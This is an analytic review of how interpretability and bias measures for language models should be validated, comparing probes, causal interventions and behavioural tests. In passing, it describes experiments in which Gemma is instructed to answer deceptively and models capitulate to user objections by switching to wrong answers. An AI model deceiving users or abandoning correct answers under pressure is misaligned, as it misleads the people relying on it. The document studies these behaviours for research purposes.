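In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) base the argument on the estimand, the exact quantity that a method is meant to measure. The estimand of a probe is decodability, meaning how well a classifier can predict the concept from the hidden state. The estimand of an intervention is the change in a chosen output when a researcher alters the representation of the concept. Because these quantities differ, a better probe or a larger dataset will not turn one into the other. Decodability can also be high for the wrong reason. If an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the hidden state and the output, the two will correlate even if the output does not depend on that hidden state.

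Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers correlations, the middle rung the effects of interventions, and the top rung what would have happened to a particular input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's hidden states, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there changes refusal on the tested prompts. They still cannot say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt.

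They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, two networks could have identical probe scores for "nurse" and "female" but respond quite differently to an intervention.

This does not make causal effect the standard for every purpose. Joshi and colleagues ask that each claim match its evidence, and a probe is good evidence that a concept is decodable. A single causal standard requires the further premise that when people say a network associates two concepts, they mean that it uses the link. That premise is plausible for a company that wants to know whether retraining removed a stereotype, but less plausible for someone studying what a network absorbed from its training text, whether or not the network acts on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) goes further than Joshi and colleagues. It recommends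 treating causal control as a necessary condition for claims about mechanisms, after an experiment in which a probe could read a concept in the model Gemma but steering did not control it.

The view that causal effect should be the reference standard is older than current language models. A 2020 causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2 measured how much of the pronoun preference passed through each component. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and then checks whether the network still does its task. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*, amnesic probing showed that a property's probing accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task. AlterRep, also from 2021, rewrites a linguistic property instead of deleting it. *Language Models as Models of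 Language* (2024), a philosophical review, cites AlterRep as evidence that BERT uses relative clause boundaries to make verbs agree with their subjects. The review describes a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. On this view, the causal measure shows how much of that information the model does use.

### When accurate probes and behaviour come apart

The argument would matter little in practice if accurate probes nearly always identified what the network uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether one accurate probe did. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about topics such as cities and chemical symbols, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded the hidden state just before it answered "True" or "False". A linear truth probe separated true statements from false ones in those hidden states with an AUROC of 0.98.

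They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find out which parts of the hidden state mattered. This second network rewrites a hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each shifted the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

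| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity of the model's output | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

With 54 features from both lists removed, the flip rate rose to 27%. The model still gave valid answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign that it had stopped functioning.

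The paper's title overstates its results. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so the direction does affect behaviour. Alignment with the probe's weights was a poor guide to which features carried that effect. But the features that contributed most to the probe's score, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its alignment, had the largest effect. The gap between features on both lists and features only on the probe's list was also smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The flip rates were then 12.2% and 8.5% respectively. The results still give the causal view substantial support. Nobody could have inferred from an AUROC of 0.98 that removing the direction would change fewer than one answer in five, and it took interventions to find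 out which way of choosing features worked.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in Pythia, a family of open language models. The study tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. At the earliest point, a probe could already read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in models of every size. Yet steering along the probe's direction had an effect equivalent to zero in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Only one combination showed a positive effect, with a z-score of 2.49. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce at least one z-score that far from zero nearly half the time. Some of this gap is expected because a model early in training cannot yet do the task and has no use for the variable. But the gap did not shrink in larger models, and by the end of training the 12-billion-parameter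 model's own outputs distinguished the answers well.

In a third study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) examined whether a better probe makes a causal effect more likely. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. They put up to 568 trivia questions to eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. For questions on which a model sometimes switched and sometimes kept its answer, they computed a direction from the mean difference between its hidden states in the two cases. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions, and decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models, using questions they had set aside.

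| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before ablation | Change after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the best direction had a detectable effect, and it removed about a quarter of the switches. The direction in the smallest model did clearly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, so a researcher relying on probes and the usual test of statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery.

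Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts causal relevance, but three models are too few to establish that. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction could matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is better supported, because chance would not usually produce a difference of 6.2 points. However, those models differ in much more than AUROC. Aamir and Bin Adil's ablation software also made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself on 13% of the episodes, with or without the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B passed the threshold at 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but they postponed its ablation to save money.

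Similar gaps appear in networks built for narrow tasks, where researchers know what a correct solution must track. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode information such as whether a Sudoku rule was broken or a maze path was valid, but ablating the probes' directions changed performance about as little as ablating random ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that three signals about nested brackets can all be decoded from networks trained on bracket sequences, but that they play different causal roles.

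### Interventions that miss their target

All of these null results could instead have occurred because the intervention failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a check for this, made before using steering to test whether a probe's direction affected a model's reasoning. The researchers applied steering at the point where the model writes its final answer, to see whether it could change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, though elsewhere in the text it changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases. They concluded that the experiment could not be interpreted and drew no causal conclusion either way. Many studies that report no effect lack such a check.

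Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, evaluate an intervention by its completeness, the extent to which it changes the targeted property, and its selectivity, the extent to which it leaves other properties unchanged. They measure both with separately trained "validation probes", which read the altered hidden state but are not used to alter it.

Suppose a researcher tries to change the gender in the hidden state for "nurse" from female to male. (These numbers are invented.) If the validation probe for gender then gives "male" a probability of 0.90, when a perfect intervention would give 1, completeness is 0.90. Suppose that a validation probe for prestige gave "high prestige" a probability of 0.80 before the intervention and 0.48 afterwards. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift divided by the largest possible shift, so it is 1 − 0.32/0.80 = 0.60.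 Canby and colleagues combine the two with the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

reliability of the intervention = 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72

This quantity is different from the reliability of a score. An intervention with a value of 0.72 could reduce the probability of "she" partly by making the nurse seem less prestigious, and the causal score would then include an effect unrelated to gender.

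Canby and colleagues applied the framework to BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT predicts a singular or plural verb. They tried to alter BERT's representation of the subject's number ("boy") without altering its representation of the nearer noun's number ("keys"). Every method showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. Linear methods did better in later layers, and nonlinear methods did better in early and middle layers.

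Canby and colleagues answer the objection by attributing the worst failures to methods that try to delete a concept, which were much less reliable than methods that replace one value with another, such as singular with plural. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, as one would expect if BERT uses the property and weak methods miss part of it. A defender of causal measures can therefore argue that bad interventions should be replaced with better ones. But this reply raises a problem for the studies above, because Tiwari and colleagues and Aamir and Bin Adil all ablated a direction, which is a form of deletion. Canby and colleagues tested more elaborate deletion methods on an older model, so their result may not carry over, but it is a reason to give less weight to an ablation that has no effect.

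A further difficulty, and a harder one to answer, is that a validation probe is itself a probe. If researchers need probes to confirm that an intervention changed gender and left prestige alone, the causal measure cannot be wholly independent of the measure it is supposed to judge. Canby and colleagues reduce the problem by training validation probes on separate data in which the two properties are uncorrelated. This makes the probes more trustworthy as checks, but researchers must still trust some probes before they can establish the causal standard.

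### Maps that fit any network

Some causal methods involve searching for the association before intervening on it. In distributed alignment search, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following and trains a map from the hidden state to new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result. The researcher copies those coordinates from one input's hidden state into another's and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

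Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden states preserve all information about the input, that every possible answer can be produced by some hidden state at each layer, and that the network solves the task. Because the hidden state still identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complex map can itself compute the algorithm's answer and then select a hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

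They also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". With a nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. In the nurse example, a researcher with a flexible enough map could therefore obtain strong causal evidence of a stereotype in a network that has never seen the word "nurse".

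The same experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest a reply. When the maps had to be linear, accuracy was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training much as the model's own performance did. A high score with a simple map is better evidence about the network because such a map cannot do the task by itself. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Measures that ablate or steer along a single direction are simpler still, so they are less exposed to the problem of the map doing the task itself. Methods that learn which directions to swap, as one of the pronoun studies did, are somewhere in between.

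However, the restriction to linear maps is only justified if networks store concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss part of an association, while a nonlinear map may produce one that the network doesn't contain. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who use probes have argued for years about how complex a probe should be, and using interventions has not resolved the question.

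### Assumptions that papers leave out

A causal conclusion always depends on assumptions as well as experimental results. Suppose a researcher patches activity from "The man said that" into one component while the network processes "The nurse said that", and "she" becomes less probable. To conclude that this component carries the stereotype, the researcher must assume that the patch did not activate a normally inactive pathway, and that the change in pronouns reflects the link between nurses and women rather than some other difference between the prompts. To conclude that the stereotype depends on this component alone, the researcher must also assume that no other component carries it.

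Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that mechanistic interpretability papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. None included a test that could have shown the causal claim to be false, although three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good validation score, such as a large ablation effect, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part.

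Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. They again found no dedicated section in a second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers. But the coders saw only basic details such as the title and abstract, which would rarely show whether a paper has one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed.

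Lin and Liu describe a case that shows what can go wrong. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to represent a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. They then activated a direction at right angles to it within the same subspace, and the behaviour changed in the same way. Someone who had tested only the first direction would have been confident that it was the one that mattered.

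Defenders of the causal standard can accept nearly all of this. Lin and Liu do not want researchers to give up causal claims. They want them to follow economics, where disputes about assumptions never ended but economists learned to state their assumptions so that critics could attack them directly. The claim that a certain intervention changes the output on certain prompts needs few assumptions, because the researcher controls the intervention and can repeat it exactly. The researcher needs the other assumptions only to say that the change happened *because of* the association. This is awkward for the standard because people wanted to know about the association, and the secure claim is only about the intervention.

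### Whether the network normally uses the direction

Steering a network shows that a direction can control its output, but not how the network normally produces that output. For example, adding a large "female" vector to a hidden state can make "she" more probable even if the network never produces such a vector by itself, or normally chooses pronouns by another route.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* offers evidence that this happens often. The study covers 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The steering vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were trained directly to produce those effects, and they were nearly at right angles to the sparse-autoencoder features specific to the concept. If the model stores the concept in those features, the most effective vectors worked by some other means. But sparse autoencoders may not recover the features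 a model uses. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

The usual reply is to rely on interventions that stay closer to the network's normal operation. Ablation removes something the network put into the hidden state, so if the output changes, the network was probably using what was removed or something that overlaps with it. Activation patching also avoids arbitrary vectors, although combining one sentence's value with another's context may still be unnatural. Steering then has a supporting role, testing whether a direction is sufficient to produce an effect. Because the best directions for steering and probing differ, failing to steer along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

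This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it narrows the standard. If steering can mislead, only the effects of some interventions can count as "causal effect".

### What a causal measure would have to pass

If a causal measure is used to judge other measures, the effect it finds should be larger than that of random directions that disturb the network equally. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for steering by giving the random vector the same length as the steering vector. Matching is harder for ablation. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared length, so ablating it does almost nothing, and nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. Random sets of sparse-autoencoder features have the same weakness, since most features are inactive on any given input. The random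 sets in the study by Tiwari and colleagues are therefore an easy comparison. The features most aligned with the probe are a much better one, because removing them took away more of the hidden state's length than removing the features on both lists (13.9% against 5.7%) but flipped only half as many answers.

The measure should also give a score near zero on a network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained on any text about nurses, so any association it appears to have must come from the method. This test takes little compute on a small model, and the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained would fail it. It matters most for methods that learn where to intervene.

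Researchers should compare interventions at an equal level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do, and measure those side effects on unrelated text, because on the test sentences they cannot be separated from the intended effect. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) separates the two more cleanly than most gender studies do. It located one or two directions that seemed to represent whether an argument is logically valid. Removing them from Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12b reduced accuracy on syllogisms to chance but hardly changed the models' predictions for ordinary text. Keeping only those directions left accuracy on syllogisms nearly intact but badly disrupted ordinary predictions.

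Finally, ablation, patching and steering should broadly agree, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measures how often models accept a piece of evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the full hidden state lowered the acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero, but steering along the identified direction changed nothing, although the same kind of steering worked in Gemma. The location of the intervention also matters. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work in which probes detected flattering agreement in several parts of a network, but steering worked only from a few attention heads in the middle layers.

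Some disagreement between causal methods is expected, because a backup component can hide the effect of an ablation but not that of steering. Agreement across many associations matters more. A researcher could score 100 occupations by ablation, patching and steering, and treat these as separate methods in a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's. If the three correlated no better with one another than with the cosine score, there would be no single causal effect to use as the standard.

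## The case for behaviour as the reference standard

A language model affects people only through its behaviour. When a model screens job applications, for example, applicants see whether it recommends an interview but not its hidden states. An internal measure is therefore trustworthy if it predicts the model's behaviour towards people. Defenders of this view would consider a cosine, probe or causal score wrong, or at least unnecessary, if it predicted nothing that a user would notice.

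Van der Wal and colleagues want good internal measures too, but they agree that any judgement about harm has to start from behaviour, because treating people differently is sometimes right. A system that detects heart conditions should take a patient's sex into account, while a system that ranks job applicants should not. The vectors for two concepts could form the same angle in both systems, so we cannot tell from the angle which system does harm.

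Behaviour also has practical advantages as a standard. Many companies keep the internals of their models private, but anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour. A behavioural test also doesn't modify the network, which avoids the worry that an intervention has put it in a state it would never reach by itself.

### Criterion validity

A criterion is an outcome that people care about for its own sake, and criterion validity is how well a test predicts it. If an employer uses a typing test to hire clerks, the criterion might be how well they do the job a year later. Psychologists call criterion validity predictive when the outcome comes after the test, as in this example, and concurrent when researchers record both at the same time.

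Convergent validity concerns agreement between two measures, neither of which is the standard, so if two typing tests disagree, either could be at fault. Criterion validity compares a measure with a standard, so if a typing test ranks clerks differently from their later job performance, the employer blames the test. Van der Wal and colleagues think the two ideas overlap so much that they discuss agreement with harmful behaviour under convergent validity. But anyone who makes behaviour the reference standard needs the distinction, because it implies that the internal measure is the one to distrust when it disagrees with a behavioural one.

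A test can predict a criterion without measuring the property it is named after. Suppose a model tends to use "he" for common occupations and "she" for rare ones. A score that reflected only word frequency would then predict the model's pronouns, and by the behavioural standard it would be a good measure of gender association. Noise in the criterion, in contrast, makes a good measure look worse than it is. If a behavioural score has a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect internal measure would correlate with it at only √0.64 = 0.80.

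### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Researchers who study bias call internal measures intrinsic and measures taken from tasks extrinsic. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes scepticism about whether intrinsic measures are worthwhile. A much-cited source of this scepticism is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020). Many researchers were then trying to remove bias from word vectors, assuming that this would make the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it for the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the usual cosine measure.

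They needed word vectors with many levels of bias, so they trained vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used two methods to make some more biased and others less. Dataset balancing changes the text before training. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training by moving chosen pairs of words, such as "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart.

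They then built a system on each set of vectors and measured whether it worked equally well for different groups. One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences in which "he" refers to a physician or "she" to a secretary, and copies with the genders swapped. The system is biased if it does better on the stereotypical versions. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where the bias is the gap in performance between tweets about different groups. For both tasks they measured precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

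If WEAT predicted behaviour, its scores would have risen and fallen with these gaps. They did so moderately for coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was moderately positive among vectors changed after training and moderately negative among those changed by altering the training text, so there was no overall correlation. The Spanish experiments showed no reliable positive correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should test applications directly rather than use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias. They answered the objection that this takes too much work by noting that finding a setting in which WEAT does predict behaviour may take just as much.

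Researchers still use the result as evidence against internal measures. For instance, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites it to argue that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

### Matching the words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics being compared mostly concerned different stereotypes. The WEAT word lists contrasted career with family, maths with arts, and science with arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. Word vectors could easily link women with secretaries but not with literature. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, correlations between different traits measured by different methods should be low, and the earlier study had mostly measured correlations of this kind.

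Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with words taken from the behavioural tests themselves. For WinoBias, these were the stereotypically male and female occupations and "he", "him", "she" and "her". They made 45 sets of vectors for each comparison and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders. They added a second internal measure, RNSB, which trains a small classifier to tell male from female words and then applies it to the occupations, much like a probe. The ranges in this table cover both algorithms and several versions of each behavioural score.

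| Behaviour | WEAT, original word lists | WEAT, matched words | RNSB, matched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Hate speech, by gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, by race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

For coreference, the content mismatch seems to explain nearly all of the earlier failure. Matching the words raised the correlation from about zero to about 0.9, with the method and task unchanged. Replacing the cosine with a classifier made much less difference.

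However, Katô and Miyao used the matched words to modify the vectors as well as to score them, so two things changed at once. In the matched comparison, they moved occupations toward or away from gendered words, and both WEAT and WinoBias detected the change. In the comparison with the original lists, they moved words for maths, art and family instead, which may have barely moved the occupations and left the WinoBias gap mostly noise. They never scored one group of vectors with the other group's words, so we cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The 0.9 therefore describes how well WEAT tracks deliberate changes to the words it measures, and it might be much lower for unmodified vectors.

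A measure can also correlate highly with biased behaviour and still be wrong about the absolute level of bias. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still did better on the stereotypical sentences, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias for this reason. Someone could use WEAT to choose the less biased of two sets of vectors, but not to establish that either was safe.

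Matching the words did not produce strong evidence of a correlation for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not make a tweet hateful, so a detector has to use the whole sentence, while WEAT uses only single words. WEAT may still be weakly related to the detector's behaviour, because if the vectors associate a group with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets from or about that group, which raises recall and lowers precision. All eight matched correlations between WEAT and a gap in precision or recall have the expected sign. But only one is significant at the 5% level, and the eight are not independent, because precision and recall come from the same detectors.

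Later work on language models is similarly mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also attributes earlier null results to mismatched metrics, and finds that bias can carry over from a pretrained model to its tasks when the same metric is applied to both. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that correlations were weak in studies that trained the model further for a task and stronger in studies that adapted it with prompts. Correlations may also be weak because researchers usually take internal measures on artificially clean sentences. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the AUROC for detecting bias was 1.0 on counterfactual text but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

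### A new internal measure with uneven agreement

In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) report much better agreement for BiasLens, which combines parts of all three kinds of internal measure. They train a probe for a concept such as "food", then steer the model along the probe's direction at every layer until the probe assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the concept being present. They use a sparse autoencoder to identify which features changed, and form the concept's vector from those changes. The bias score is the difference between that vector's cosine similarities with the vectors for two reference concepts, such as "positive" and "negative".

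The behavioural test had three models classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative, and measured in four ways whether a topic such as food or service affected the classification. BiasLens was also compared with two existing measures of gender bias in occupations. One was SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences, and the other used perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is under a model.

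| Measure compared with BiasLens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1 between reviews on the topic and other reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in recall for positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to a change of sentiment word | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in the overall mix of predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SEAT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

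The paper's abstract reports agreement above 0.85, but only four of the twelve behavioural correlations are that high, and the average is 0.43. Each correlation is also based on only six topics, so its magnitude has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Five of the twelve meet that threshold, and one of those five is negative.

In all three models, BiasLens agrees better with SEAT than with perplexity. A method effect would produce this pattern, because SEAT and BiasLens both use cosines. The strongest evidence that BiasLens predicts behaviour is that it tracked the gap in F1 fairly well in every model. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that its internal measure also correlates with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

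### Internal differences without behavioural ones

So far, internal measures have been criticised for failing to predict behaviour. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, argue conversely that behavioural tests miss biases that internal measures can detect. They studied how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B represent the competence of a user who asks a question about work.

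Fuentes and Mueller's direction for expertise is the mean difference from sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" to sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years." A prompt's expertise score is the position of its last token along this direction. They gave the models 100 questions for each of 20 occupations and added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, since a model might write more complex answers for users it represents as experts. They collected five answers to each question, or 10,000 per group.

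The expertise scores differed between groups. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, they were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Not all the differences followed familiar stereotypes, since scores in Gemma-2-9B were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income, so the behavioural test could detect some differences.

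Fuentes and Mueller then steered the models to test whether the direction could affect their output. Adding it made answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. They also gave each model 111 résumés for an IT job, each under names suggesting a Black or White woman or man, and asked whether to hire the candidate.

| Model | Hired with direction subtracted | Hired without steering | Hired with direction added | Range across the four groups, without steering |
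|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 46.8% to 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.6% to 80.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 94.6% to 95.5% |

Steering moved the hiring rate by as much as 54 percentage points, while the differences between groups were small and not significant.

If behaviour is the reference standard, the differences in expertise scores between Hispanic and White users are a false positive, because the model's answers to the two groups do not differ. A doctor who judged blood tests only by symptoms would likewise have to call a result a false positive when it revealed an infection before the patient felt ill.

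A defender of the standard can answer that tests of reading level and a hiring decision cover only two of the things these models do. The same direction might affect what salary a model suggests, or whether it accepts a user's account of a technical problem. Fuentes and Mueller themselves cite work in which adversarial prompts or further training brought back behaviour that developers had trained out of a model. If a wider test finds a difference between groups, the expertise score will have predicted it, which counts in the score's favour under the behavioural standard.

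The existing tests could also be more sensitive. The 95% interval for each group's hiring rate in Gemma-2-2B is about ±9 percentage points, and Llama-3-8B accepted nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap between groups. Researchers could detect smaller effects by comparing decisions on the same résumé under different names, or by recording the probability of "Yes" instead of only the answer.

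The evidence for a hidden bias also has weaknesses. Fuentes and Mueller write in their main text that the internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task, but their appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores there. If the appendix is right, the internal measure and behaviour agreed about hiring. In the question task the internal scores did differ, but the steering added five times the full difference between the expert and novice sentences. If the difference between two groups of users is a small fraction of the amount added by steering, its effect on the answers could be real but too small to notice. In Llama-3-8B, steering along the expertise direction changed the decisions, but rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the model is very unlikely to have relied on that direction in the usual way.

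Widening the range of behaviour can make the standard useless. If a defender of an internal measure can always appeal to some behaviour that nobody has tested yet, no internal score can count as a false alarm. To prevent this, researchers would have to fix the range of tests before looking at the internal scores. But van der Wal and colleagues point out that people can use a language model in an unbounded number of ways, and that results from one use may not carry over to another. Outside the tested range, an internal measure may be the only warning available. They see this as a good reason to have such measures, provided that researchers then test the expectations these measures raise.

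### Which behaviour?

Behaviour can serve as a single standard only if different behavioural measures roughly agree. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared two measures on the same set of harmful stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, drawn from a survey of the community. Using the same stereotypes for both measures rules out the mismatch of content that made the earlier studies of word vectors misleading.

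The token-probability measure checks whether a model gives a stereotype a higher probability in a sentence about an LGBTQ+ person than in the same sentence about someone else. For the entailment measure, Felkner and colleagues first trained each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested whether it judged that "Riley is just confused" follows from a premise such as "Riley is nonbinary". The correct answer is no, and the model is biased if it gives "follows" a higher probability after that premise than after "Riley is cisgender". Both scores are the percentage of cases that go in the stereotypical direction, so 50 means no overall lean.

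Felkner and colleagues tried eight reasonable ways to turn the entailment probabilities into a score. Across 18 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the best of the eight shared only 33% of its variance with the token-probability score (a correlation of 0.57). The entailment scores often disagreed with one another as well. Only five of the 28 pairs shared more than half of their variance, and some of those had very similar formulas.

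The disagreement between token-probability and entailment scores would matter to a company that retrains its network to weaken a stereotype. Felkner and colleagues tested nine models, each in its original form and after two kinds of further training meant to reduce bias. All 18 retrained models had lower token-probability scores than the originals, but only 10 improved on the simplest entailment score. For one version of BERT, the token-probability score fell from 70.7 to 58.5 while the entailment score rose from 63.2 to 79.5.

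Some of this disagreement may come from the procedure. The models first had to learn the entailment task, so the two scores describe slightly different networks. Felkner and colleagues also trained each model only once, and the largest had 1.6 billion parameters. Current models can judge entailment from a prompt alone, so the two measures might agree more closely for them.

Still, similar conflicts appear elsewhere. Among the unmodified hate speech detectors that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built, precision for tweets about men was 10 points higher than for tweets about women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. The gap in recall was the same for both. In the review task of Gao and colleagues, the gap in F1 for Llama 3.1 8B correlated at −0.83 with the measure of sensitivity to sentiment words. When two criteria conflict that strongly, no internal measure can correlate with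 both at more than √((1 − 0.83)/2) = 0.29.

A company with one use in mind can avoid the problem by choosing the behaviour that matters to it. A recruiter, for example, can use hiring decisions as the criterion and ignore entailment. The choice is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, and Felkner and colleagues recommend combining token probabilities, entailment and tests in realistic use.

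### People as a second criterion

Researchers can also compare an internal measure with human behaviour instead of the network's. Caliskan and colleagues first checked WEAT this way, against the Implicit Association Test (IAT). As van der Wal and colleagues describe the result, concepts with larger IAT effects in people also had larger WEAT scores.

This criterion suits the claim that a network has absorbed the associations people hold, but it provides no evidence that the network acts on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues complain that researchers later came to use WEAT as a predictor of bias through "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

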